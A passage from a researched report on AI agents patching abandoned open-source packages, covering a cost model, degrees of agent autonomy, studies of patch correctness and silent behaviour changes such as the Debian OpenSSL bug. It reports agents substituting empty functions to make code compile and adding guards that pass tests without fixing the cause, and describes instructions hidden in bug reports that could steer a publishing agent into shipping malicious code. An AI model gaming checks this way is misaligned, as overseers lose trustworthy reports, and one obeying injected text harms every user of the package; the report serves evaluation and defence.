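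The break-even point is a 1% chance of attack. This is often the more useful number, because nobody knows *p* for a small package, but people can usually say whether it seems well above or well below 1%. Better testing lowers the break-even point. If it cuts *b* from 5% to 1%, the right side drops to $3,000, and patching is worthwhile even at a 0.5% chance of attack, as long as the extra testing costs less than $500.

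You can use the same calculation to compare all six options by subtracting the right side from the left for each one and picking the option with the largest result. The table keeps the 2% chance of attack and the $1,000,000 loss, and every other figure is made up to show the method.

| Option | *q* | *b* | *c* | Loss prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0% | 1% | $500 | $20,000 | $1,500 | $18,500 |
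| Replace | 5% | 10% | $6,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| Isolate | 50% | 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Patch | 30% | 5% | $2,000 | $14,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Upgrade | 5% | 20% | $5,000 | $19,000 | $25,000 | −$6,000 |
| Rewrite | 10% | 30% | $20,000 | $18,000 | $50,000 | −$32,000 |

Removal is clearly the best option where it is possible. A mediocre filter is worth more here than a decent patch because it rarely breaks anything, and a company could install the filter today and patch later. Upgrading scores poorly only because the table counts a single flaw. An upgrade that fixed three such flaws would gain $32,000, compared with $21,000 for three separate patches. A rewrite would have to fix many more flaws than that to pay off, which is why Sumner's long list of memory bugs matters to his case.

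### What the rule leaves out

The rule's most serious omission is harm to other people. A company working out *L* will count its own losses, but not those of customers whose data leaks or of strangers whom attackers reach through its servers. It can follow the rule sensibly and still leave open a flaw that does far more damage to others than to the company. Anyone who publishes a fix for a package should count the losses of everyone who depends on that package.

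The rule also uses averages, which don't account for the added harm when a patch breaks something for all users at once. Without a patch, about 200 of 10,000 companies with the numbers above would suffer an attack over the year, at a total cost of $200 million. The patch has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking something for all of them on the same day, at a cost of $1 billion. The average cost of breakage is therefore only $50 million, so patching is still the better choice under the rule. But if the 10,000 users include most of a country's hospitals, disrupting them all on the same day is much worse than the same number of disruptions spread over a year, because the hospitals can't cover for each other. Releasing the patch to a small share of users first removes much of this danger.

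Publishing a patch also raises the risk for users who don't install it, as the previous section explained. And a fork needs someone to maintain it for years, while *c* covers only the work of one fix.

### When the agent proposes and a person decides

How much authority to give the agent is a separate decision from which repair to make. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent writes and explains the change, and a person decides whether to merge it. This fits projects with plenty of expert reviewers. In May 2025, Microsoft began experimenting with a coding agent on the core code of its .NET platform, one of its most closely watched projects.

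The best argument for having a person review an agent's changes and make the decisions is that someone who knows the project can often tell what the program is for, which tests can't show. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes this arrangement on a WordPress plugin for managing documents, which Balter started in 2011. He made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024, and the plugin once went 14 months without a release. More than 2,000 sites were using it, one of which turned out to be the intranet of the UK Ministry of Justice. In 2026, up to early November, the plugin had 756 commits, 478 of them by agents. Balter read every change and made the decisions himself. He says reviewing now takes minutes instead of evenings, although he failed four times before learning how to work with an agent.

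Balter thinks open source projects die when catching up takes more effort than ignoring them, and that agents have made catching up easy. But his plugin was more neglected than abandoned. He still had the right to merge and publish, and a volunteer named Neil James had helped maintain it for years. If a package's owner is gone, nobody can accept an agent's proposed changes.

Reading every change is also slow. Balter's 478 commits to one plugin come to about eleven a week, which one person can manage. If each of the 713 dead repositories in Nesbitt's survey needed one change a month, someone would have to read about 165 a week, in code they had never seen. GitHub (2026) says that agents' changes often arrive with no clear record of what the agent tried, what it checked or where it needs human judgement. GitHub was introducing a product meant to help, but reviewers will recognise the problem.

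### When the agent merges after automatic checks

An agent can instead merge its own change as soon as a set of automatic checks passes, leaving a person to decide when to publish. Many of the tools for this already exist. GitHub offers a feature that fixes whatever blocks a merge, such as a failing test, and its AI reviewer can approve changes. Sottiaux said in an interview that every change at OpenAI must pass an AI security scan, which blocks the merge if it finds a problem. He thinks such models are better than people at finding bugs, and wants people to discuss whether a change is worth making.

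This arrangement is useful because nobody has to wait, every change gets the same checks, and a mistake doesn't reach users straight away. Sumner separated merging from publishing for the same reason. When all tests passed, he was confident enough to commit to the Rust version, but not yet to release it.

An agent may satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked agents to make all the code compile, they substituted empty functions for those that wouldn't. He noticed because he was reading their output, and he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. In an abandoned package with only a few old tests, an empty function might pass every check.

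AI reviewers catch only some of this. In Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, the best pair of models found 66.2% of the critical bugs in GitHub's own benchmark, at $3 per change. That figure doesn't cover people, so Sottiaux could still be right that they do worse. Merging automatically seems reasonable for a project with tests as thorough as Bun's, but for most abandoned packages somebody would have to write those tests first.

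### When the agent publishes alone

The final step is to let the agent release its change to users without a person approving it. The best reason for this is speed during an attack. If attackers' agents start probing within minutes of a public fix, as Madhavapeddy saw, holding a fix until Monday for approval gives them more time. Thousands of small packages may also have no competent person to ask, so without automatic release they would realistically get no fix.

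But a mistake can reach every user before anyone has looked at it, and there may be nobody watching for complaints. The agent also becomes a target for attackers, because it needs a key that can publish under a trusted name and it reads bug reports written by strangers. An attacker who hides instructions in a report and gets the agent to follow them could send malicious code to every user of the package, which is worse than most of the flaws the agent is meant to fix.

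The decision rule can help determine when releasing a fix sooner is worth the added risk of breakage. Suppose a person's review delays a release by a day and lowers the chance of breakage from 5% to 4%, which saves each user $1,000 on average. If the chance of attack is 2% per year, the delay costs each user about $38 on average, so it is better to wait. If attackers are breaking into 1% of users' systems every day, the delay costs $7,000 per user, and the agent should publish immediately, provided its owner has limited it to small fixes that users can easily undo.

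## How an agent writes a security patch and how often it is right

How much freedom to give an agent depends heavily on how often its patches are right. Published success rates for AI-written security patches range from 26% to over 99%, mostly because researchers define success differently. Following an agent through one patch makes these definitions easier to understand.

### The patching loop

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe an agent's work as a repeated cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. Suppose a C library copies text from a document into a block of memory with room for 1,000 characters, and someone reports that it crashes on a document with 5,000. An agent would usually go through these steps:

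1. Reproduce the flaw. The agent builds the library and opens the reported document. If the library doesn't crash, the agent can't yet tell whether the report is wrong or its own build differs from the reporter's.
2. Find the cause. A crash usually leaves a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. The agent reads them and follows the text back to the place where the code should have checked its length.
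3. Edit the code. The fix might be a two-line check that refuses text that doesn't fit.
4. Build the changed library. Compiler errors send the agent back to the edit.
5. Run the project's tests, to find out whether the change broke anything they cover.
6. Replay the attack by opening the 5,000-character document again.
7. Revise. If any check failed, the agent reads the error and tries another edit, or looks for the cause again.

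An agent can misidentify the cause of a crash even with a good stack trace. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* that the fault may lie in data shared across the whole program that a function outside the trace changed before the crash. An agent that reads only the functions in the trace will then patch the symptom. The paper also cites earlier research suggesting that models write better patches when they produce the new code and another program works out which lines changed.

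A single replay can mislead too, because something other than the patch may have stopped the attack. The security consultancy Trail of Bits (2026) has published instructions that require a patching agent to run the same attack three times. The attack must succeed against the original code, fail against the patched code, and succeed again after the agent removes the patch.

Even then, the replay tests only one way of reaching the flaw. If two functions copy text into that block of memory and the agent adds a check to only one of them, the reported document no longer crashes the library, but a slightly different one still does. Much of the disagreement over success rates is about whether such a patch counts as a fix.

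### Four ways to build a patching agent

Early results were poor. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) reports that Google's pioneering attempt fixed 15% of the crashes in its own data set. DARPA, the US defence research agency, then ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which fully automated systems had to find and patch flaws planted in real open-source projects. The contest ended in August 2025, and Xu and colleagues report that the finalists found 54 of 70 flaws and correctly patched 43. In an earlier DARPA contest, held from 2013 to 2016, systems worked on compiled programs without source code. Owners of abandoned closed-source products also lack the source code, but most recent research assumes that the agent can read it.

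To test how much a patching system's design matters, Xu and colleagues rebuilt three designs that the finalists had used and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 19 of the competition's Java flaws.

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | A program runs the steps in a set order and calls the model to write the patch | Cheap, but can't change its approach when the usual one fails |
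| Single agent | One model chooses the next step and the tool for it | Can search in the wrong direction for a long time |
| Several agents | Different agents take on different parts of the job | Expensive, and may drift off course on complex flaws |
| General coding agent | An ordinary coding agent gets the task with no special patching machinery | Uses far more tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for |

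Claude Code fixed 16 of the 19 flaws, while the best specialised system, a team of agents running on GPT-5, fixed 13. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models, so some of the difference may come from the model rather than the design. The result still suggests that someone looking after abandoned packages can start with an off-the-shelf agent instead of building a patching system. The specialised designs fixed some flaws that Claude Code missed, so they might be worth trying when it fails.

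The agents had a lot of help. For each flaw, the benchmark gave them a working attack, a container in which the program was known to build, a set of tests, and the commit that introduced the flaw. A patch counted as correct if it stopped that attack and passed the tests.

### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

Google DeepMind's AI agent CodeMender had placed 72 security fixes in live open-source projects by October 2025, according to *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and software flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

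In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016, feeding each program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Its reports suit a patching agent well because each includes an input that reproduces the flaw.

According to Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), CodeMender receives the crash details and the surrounding code, explores several possible causes in parallel, and writes a patch. The system then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its tests. If so, it attaches the patch to the report that goes to the maintainer. During the current trial phase, Google's engineers also review the patches. Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches the engineers reject or how many the maintainers accept.

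The service covers memory errors in enrolled C and C++ projects that keep their fuzzing targets (small programs that pass inputs to the project's code) working. Google withholds patches from any project that restricts AI-written code, so one with libxml2's rules would get none. An abandoned project that enrolled years ago might receive a good patch in a private report that nobody opens. The service could be much more useful to someone who has taken over an abandoned library and can enrol the fork.

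### The FLAWED study

The 26% figure comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym describes patches that look like fixes but contain defects), by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They tested two leading models on six serious flaws whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

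| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges on a machine they can already use | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome on macOS | Escape the browser's sandbox after some action by the user | 8.3 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message server | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
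| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Run code by planting instructions in text the agent reads | 10.0 |

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both in versions for approved security work. Each model worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking tool, and free exploration. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style, detail and accuracy. They ran each combination of mode and prompt 20 times, which gave 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in all. They left out 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have looked up the official fix.

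A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no mistaken change to what the program does. Both models graded every patch, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, and the program otherwise behaves as before | 26.0% |
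| Flaw fixed, but unrelated behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw left open, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

Patches that did both kinds of damage were rare, at 2.1% of the total according to SANS, a security training organisation. Mierczuk and colleagues found that the models more often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a guard that made the tests pass but left the underlying cause in place.

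Even when the prompt contained only carefully checked guidance, the success rate was just 31%. It was 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the right fix.

More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile. The Spring AI flaw, for example, let text from a user reach a component that runs expressions as code. The proper fix is to replace that component with a restricted version, but both models often left it in place and neutralised certain characters in the text instead. That stops the known attack, but an attacker may get through by writing the malicious text differently.

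An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automatic checks. Generating 20 patches and keeping the best is affordable at those prices, but how well it works depends on the flaw. If the attempts were independent and each had a 26% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly be right. But the success rate for one of the six flaws was only 3%, and at that rate 20 attempts would produce a clean patch less than half the time. Someone would also have to identify the clean patch among the others, which costs much more than generating them.

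### Trail of Bits' objections

On 15 September, Trail of Bits replied in a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Its analysts had gone through the published code and data, and they objected to several choices:

- The researchers picked the six flaws because they were hard to fix. Success rates ranged from 3% to 60% among them, so the average depends heavily on the selection.
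- Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix. They account for 22% of the data.
- One of the three modes, with 36% of the data, barred agents from building or running code.
- Both models ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, although higher ones were available.
- Agents with a working attack had instructions to stop once their patch defeated it. The graders then marked them down for routes the attack didn't use.

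Trail of Bits then counted the results again without the wrong-fix prompts and the mode that barred testing. Of the remaining 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the attack the researchers had supplied.

The objection to the wrong-fix prompts is clearly right about the headline figure. An average over good and bad instructions depends on how many bad ones the researchers chose to write, so it isn't useful. But the models did poorly even without those prompts, since the rate was still only 31% with correct guidance. The ban on testing probably matters more, because it removes most of the patching loop. Trail of Bits reports how many of the 3,067 patches blocked the attack, but it would also help to know how many were clean fixes by 1Password's definition.

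The grading was also unreliable. When models graded their own patches, their choice among five outcomes matched the human reviewers' choice in only 65.9% of the cases checked. They penalised some correct changes and missed some real errors. The official Linux fix itself contained a mistake, and the graders flagged it in only 24 of the 248 AI patches that repeated it. The true success rate could therefore be above or below 26%.

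Both sides have something to gain. 1Password sells password-management software, and FLAWED was the first project of its new research team, so a striking result was good publicity. 1Password presented the result under the heading "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review". In October the company retitled its summary, where it now concedes that the constraints it chose may have held the tools back. The two accounts also differ on what the researchers had expected, which was a failure rate above 30% according to the paper and a success rate above 67% according to the summary.

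Trail of Bits sells security reviews and runs a patching programme with OpenAI, which made one of the two models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the programme as pairing AI research with expert human review. Mierczuk and colleagues used the programme's patches as a case study, so Trail of Bits was also defending its own work. To its credit, Trail of Bits agrees that their criticism of its patch for the web server freenginx was correct. 1Password also deserves credit for publishing the data that made the reanalysis possible.

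### How often people get it wrong

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a much angrier critique, makes one point that is hard to dismiss, which is that FLAWED compares the models with nobody. In the two projects where the study did examine a human fix, that fix was defective as well. One was the Linux fix. The other was freenginx, where an agent's patch left one vulnerable path open and introduced a new crash. The maintainer rejected it and wrote a fix that covered all three paths but introduced the same crash.

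Trail of Bits has better data on how often people's fixes are incomplete. Its consultants report flaws to clients and routinely check the fixes. The developers' first fix was incomplete for 283 (12.5%) of 2,265 flaws from 2024 to 2026. Those developers maintained the software, had detailed reports, and knew that someone would check their work. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the flaw completely.

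These figures can't be compared directly with the 53.9%, because the human fixes were for all sorts of flaws, not six hard ones, and nobody has given people and agents the same tasks. But they do show that agents shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection. For most software, a sensible standard would be something like one incomplete fix in ten.

### What the rates count

In the earlier example of a library that copies text in two places, a patch that guards only one of them can block the supplied attack. Such a patch accurately counts as a success in the 86% and as a failure in FLAWED. The 86% is high partly because many of the agents were told to keep working until they had blocked that attack. It measures whether an agent can finish its loop, but a user needs to know whether the patch will stop the next attacker.

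By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests from Patch the Planet and had merged 126 of them, or 68%. Of the 60 they did not merge, they rejected only four on technical grounds, and most of the rest were replaced, rewritten or applied elsewhere. The merge rate therefore understates the quality of the patches in some ways. It also overstates the agents' ability, because engineers directed them and checked the results. In October, Trail of Bits reported that its own review had found 21 regressions (defects that the patches had introduced) in over 130 merged pull requests. None of them broke a security protection.

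METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) finds a similar gap in ordinary programming. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current ones may do better.

The highest figure comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which patches software for selected partners. Lbath and colleagues report that 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. But people roll back a fix only if they notice it has broken something, and a patch that leaves part of the flaw open causes no complaints until somebody exploits it.

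| Success rate | What counted as success | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | All known routes closed, no mistaken change in behaviour | FLAWED, all conditions |
| 46% | All known routes closed, no new flaw | The same patches |
| 68% | Maintainers merged the pull request | Patch the Planet, with engineers checking |
| 84% | Supplied attack blocked and tests passed | Claude Code on 19 Java flaws, in Xu and colleagues' study |
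| 86% | Supplied attack blocked | FLAWED patches from agents that could run code and had no wrong-fix orders |
| 87.5% | Consultants found the flaw fully fixed | First fixes by human developers |
| 99.5% | Nobody rolled the fix back | OpenAI's Defense Factory |

The 46% and 26% rows define success in the right way for deciding whether to trust an unreviewed patch, but they cover an unusually hard set of flaws. The 84% and 86% rows define success too generously. The success rate for a typical flaw in a small package is probably somewhere between these two pairs of figures, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate.

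### The November review and newer models

Lbath and colleagues, at the US standards agency NIST and universities in France and the United States, collected some 53,000 papers, company reports and other sources. They rated AI systems on autonomy, which ranges from doing nothing to choosing their own targets, and on correctness. On the correctness scale, a system is "capable" if most of its results are correct but each is still worth checking, and "expert" if its results are correct about as often as an expert's.

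One assessment concludes that agents have been able to patch real software without human intervention since October 2025. Publicly available systems do this at the "capable" level. Only systems restricted to selected partners have reached the "expert" level, around September 2026, and the main example is the Defense Factory. The assessment also describes writing and checking patches as the least measured part of the field, with much of the evidence coming from the systems' own developers. The expert rating for patching is therefore much less certain than the expert rating for finding flaws, which independent parties have confirmed.

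Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so volunteers can use them without a company's approval. On a benchmark of real CVEs, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the flaws, while GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84%. Lbath and colleagues infer from this and other results that open-weight models can patch at the capable level, but they found no direct demonstration on real software.

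GPT-5.5 is also one of the two models that produced the 26% result in FLAWED. The same model can fix more than four-fifths of the flaws in one test and do badly in another, which is a good reason not to quote any single figure as the success rate of AI patching.

The models in FLAWED are no longer current. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, and Lbath and colleagues were already using Opus 5.5 to help with their review. Newer models will probably do better on the same six flaws, but a newer version doesn't guarantee a large gain. On the CVE benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within three points of GPT-5.5. 1Password has released its tools, and anyone with a few hundred dollars can run a smaller version of the experiment on a newer model. But the official fixes have been public for months, so a fair test would need new flaws, because a newer model may have learned the published fixes in training.

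### Code with few tests, no working build and no expert

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maintained projects. Trail of Bits chooses participants for Patch the Planet from maintainers who apply, and Google's service works only on enrolled projects with working fuzzing targets. An abandoned package may lack most of the resources these agents had, such as working fuzzing targets.

The most serious loss is a working build. An old package may need a compiler or library version that is hard to find, and perhaps only its author knew the right settings. Without a build, the agent can't reproduce the flaw, compile its edit, run the tests or replay the attack, so it has to write the patch from reading alone. This will be normal for some abandoned packages, although Trail of Bits had good reason to object when FLAWED imposed it on agents that could have run the code. The same is true of bad guidance,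 because nobody is around to correct a five-year-old bug report that names the wrong cause. The harshest conditions in FLAWED may therefore be closer to work on abandoned code than to ordinary development.

Many abandoned packages are small enough for an agent to read in full, and the fix is often confined to one function. The six flaws in FLAWED, by contrast, were in large projects such as Chrome and the Linux kernel, and fixing them took changes in several places. If an agent can also build and run a small package, it seems likely to succeed far more often than 26% of the time. This is a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test by having agents patch old flaws in small packages whose correct fixes are known.

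If a package has too few tests, an agent can write more before it edits the code, but it has to infer from that code what the package is supposed to do. Trail of Bits advises projects to give agents two documents, one on what counts as a security flaw and one on how the project wants fixes written. Its engineers wrote this guidance for the GPAC project to reflect how the maintainers want bugs reproduced and fixed. For an abandoned package, someone would have to reconstruct the guidance from the code and old discussions.

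Abandoned software has no maintainer to correct an agent's patch. Maintainers asked for security-related changes in 33 of the 126 Patch the Planet pull requests they merged, either to repair the fix or to extend what it covered. Without their review, about a quarter of those patches would have gone out in a weaker form, even though Trail of Bits' engineers had already checked them. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running them rather than inspecting them, and to keep people who know the code as final reviewers for now. When those people have left, the testing advice is still easy to follow, but the review advice is not.

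In the previous section's example, with a 2% chance of attack, the patch prevented an average loss of $14,000. If the patch's chance of failing rises from 30% to 54%, as in FLAWED, the average loss prevented drops to about $9,200. Under the decision rule, patching is then worthwhile only if the chance of breakage is below about 7%. In FLAWED, 20.1% of patches fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, although many of those changes would cost much less than the $100,000 assumed in the example.

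It makes sense to have the agent spend its first hours on an abandoned package getting it to build and run, before asking for a patch. If the agent succeeds, it can test each patch and try again when one fails, and a failed attempt costs a few dollars. If it doesn't, a filter or a sandbox around the package is probably a better use of the money than a patch that nobody can run.

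## How a fix changes behaviour without anyone noticing

A patch can close a flaw and still change unrelated behaviour, as a fifth of the patches in the FLAWED study did. If such a change makes the program crash, somebody will probably complain. A silent behaviour change is one that no test, error or release note reveals. The program keeps running, but some people get different results than before.

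### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and a careful programmer might test fifty. People assume that the program treats the rest much like the tested ones. Years of use support that assumption for old code, but not for a line that an agent has just added.

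Programmers often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that a test can run a changed line without checking the result that line affects. They also describe an early experiment in which the patched program, a PHP interpreter, helped run the tests used to judge it.

Even tests that cover all the documented behaviour can miss a change that harms users, because users also rely on behaviour that nobody promised them. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, if a program has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour. Suppose a function lists the files in a folder, and its documentation doesn't mention their order. For ten years the list happens to be alphabetical, and someone writes a script that emails the last report in the list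 to a client because its name contains the latest date. If a patch changes which report comes last, the client gets an old one. The function's tests still pass, because the patch changed nothing that the documentation promised.

### How fixes cause silent changes

| Change | How a fix causes it | What a user might see |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter input check | The new check rejects more than the dangerous input | A valid old file no longer opens |
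| New default | The fix turns off a risky option for everyone who never set it | A program that relied on the option returns less data |
| Swallowed error | The new code skips bad data instead of crashing | A report has missing rows and no warning |
| Different order, rounding or timing | The new code sorts, calculates or waits differently | An invoice is a cent off |
| Removed feature | The fix deletes the code that crashed | A field that used to contain data is always empty |
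| New version of a dependency | An upgrade brings in everything else its developers changed | Any of these |

Agents do several of these things in practice. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, an agent stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, another agent prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, which changed the number of faces in the loaded model. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), an agent working on the command-line program nushell removed a specific check and suppressed the corresponding error everywhere.

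A patch can also turn a crash into a wrong answer. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, and the program crashed when it later tried to read that array. The developers corrected the packing, whereas an agent added a check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array. If the first argument was itself an array, the program passed the check, treated that array as the whole list and continued with the wrong data.

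In *CodeMechanic*, Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) try to avoid unnoticed changes in behaviour by allowing only one kind of patch, a check that ends the program just before it would access the wrong memory. They describe these patches as temporary. A program stopping is usually easier to notice than a wrong answer, but their example ends the program with `exit(0)`, the conventional signal for success, so a script that runs the program might not detect the failure.

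CodeMechanic's developers also inspected 132 patches, from their system and two others, that had stopped the supplied attack. Of these, 58 (44%) broke something the program was supposed to do. Some of CodeMechanic's checks were too strict and shut the program down on valid input. Another ten patches, all from the other two systems, could silently mishandle malformed input, for example by discarding it or cutting it short. All three systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from mid-2025, so current agents may do better.

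### An invented example: the file parser

Suppose an abandoned C program reads files from weather stations. Each file gives the length of the station's name, followed by the name itself. The program has room for 64 bytes (one byte per character here), but it never checks the length:

```c
char name[64];
unsigned n = read_length(file);
read_bytes(file, name, n);
add_station(name, n);
```

An attacker can send a file with a 5,000-byte name and overwrite the memory after `name`. An agent adds a check:

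```c
char name[64];
unsigned n = read_length(file);
if (n >= sizeof name)
    return BAD_FILE;
read_bytes(file, name, n);
add_station(name, n);
```

The attack now fails. The project's twelve sample files still load, because their names are all shorter than 30 bytes. The agent adds the attack file as a thirteenth test, and every line of the patch now runs during the tests.

But the check should have been `n > sizeof name`. C programmers often reserve one byte for a marker at the end of a piece of text, so `>=` looks like a sensible precaution. This program passes the length along with the name, so it doesn't need the marker. The two checks differ only for names of exactly 64 bytes. Stations built before 2004 padded every name with spaces to that length, so the patched program rejects every file they produced.

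A researcher studying rainfall since 1985 runs the program on a folder of 9,000 files. Her script skips any file that returns an error, because a few were always damaged. Since the fix, it has also skipped every file from the older stations, so her averages are wrong, with no obvious sign of trouble. People who have only recent files don't notice any change.

Random testing would probably miss this too. If the file stores the length in two bytes, there are 65,536 possible lengths and only one reveals the mistake. A tester would need to try about 45,000 random lengths to have a 50% chance of finding it. Testing with one real file from 1985 would expose the mistake, but the project's samples don't include one, and the person who knew about the padding has left.

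### The Debian OpenSSL bug

The best-known silent change in a security library came from an attempt to get rid of a warning. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, traces it to April 2006, when a user of the Debian distribution reported a problem with OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes in running programs, kept warning that OpenSSL used memory before anything had set its value. Kurt Roeckx, who worked on Debian's OpenSSL package, found that the warnings came from two lines in the random number generator.

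Encryption keys are safe only if nobody can guess the random numbers behind them. OpenSSL collects unpredictable data in a pool and calculates its random numbers from that. A function called `RAND_add` puts data into the pool, and one called `RAND_bytes` produces the random numbers. Both contained the same line:

```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

This line mixes the contents of a block of memory, `buf`, into the pool. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains why the line mattered in `RAND_add` but hardly at all in `RAND_bytes`. In `RAND_bytes`, it mixed in whatever the calling program had left in that memory, which added little. OpenSSL already had a build option that turned it off there to suit a tool similar to Valgrind. In `RAND_add`, it was how all the unpredictable data entered the pool.

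On 1 May, Roeckx asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both lines. He admitted he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Roeckx hadn't named the two functions, posted a patch or made clear that he planned to ship the change to all of Debian's users. He removed both lines. According to Debian's advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), the changed package entered the development branch on 17 September 2006. It reached the stable release the following April.

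After that, almost the only thing that varied in the pool was the process ID, a number up to 32,767 that the operating system gives each running program. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that OpenSSH's key-making program could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size. An attacker could generate them all in advance and, at ten guesses a second, try every one in less than an hour. OpenSSL can return an error when its pool holds too little randomness, but users saw none because `RAND_add` still raised the estimate of the pool's randomness as if the data had gone in.

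When a reader suggested tests, Cox replied that he couldn't think of a plausible one that would have caught the bug. The numbers from any single run looked random. Someone would have had to compare runs to see the fault, and even then the process ID usually made their output differ. Cox thinks people would have noticed much sooner if every computer had generated the same key.

In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a former administrator at a marketing company recalls finding in 2007 that over half of the company's new Debian servers shared one key. The administrator set up test servers to investigate, but the problem disappeared because checking things by hand started a few extra programs, which changed the process ID and therefore the key. The administrator replaced the duplicate keys and never reported them. Luciano Bello found the bug about a year later, apparently by accident,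 when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting repeats. Debian announced it on 13 May 2008, almost twenty months after the change that caused it.

Installing the corrected package didn't repair keys that people had already made, so they had to replace every one. Some had copied weak keys to computers that had never run Debian. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports daily scans of more than 50,000 web servers, which found 751 with weak certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable nearly six months later. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck, 2024) reports that 855 of 355,055 keys that organisations use to sign email still came from the broken generator. Most of those were copies of one company's key.

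People still disagree about whom to blame. A comment under Edge's article quotes the lesson OpenSSL developer Ben Laurie drew from the case, "Never fix a bug you don't understand." Cox blames the process. OpenSSL's developers had used an undocumented trick in two places that looked alike, and a short exchange on a mailing list replaced a proper review. Cox's view seems more useful, because Roeckx knew he didn't understand the code and did ask. Laurie's rule would also forbid most work on abandoned software, since often nobody fully understands it.

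A more practical version is to find everything that depends on a line before removing or restricting it, and to work out what each caller needs from it. In `RAND_add`, this would have shown that the function's whole purpose was to run that line. An agent can do this search in minutes, but left to themselves, agents often edit the place where the tool reports a problem, as Roeckx did. When Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex on an older set of flaws, 81% of its patches changed a function listed in the crash report. Where the developers had fixed the fault somewhere else, 64% of Codex's patches still changed a listed function.

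### How often agents' patches behave differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measured hidden differences in ordinary bug fixes. The researchers took 877 patches, written by three AI tools, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had edited for their own fix. When the researchers ran each project's full tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

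They then built PatchDiff, which shows an AI model the tool's patch and the developers' patch and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to exclude unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' full tests had missed 215 of these.

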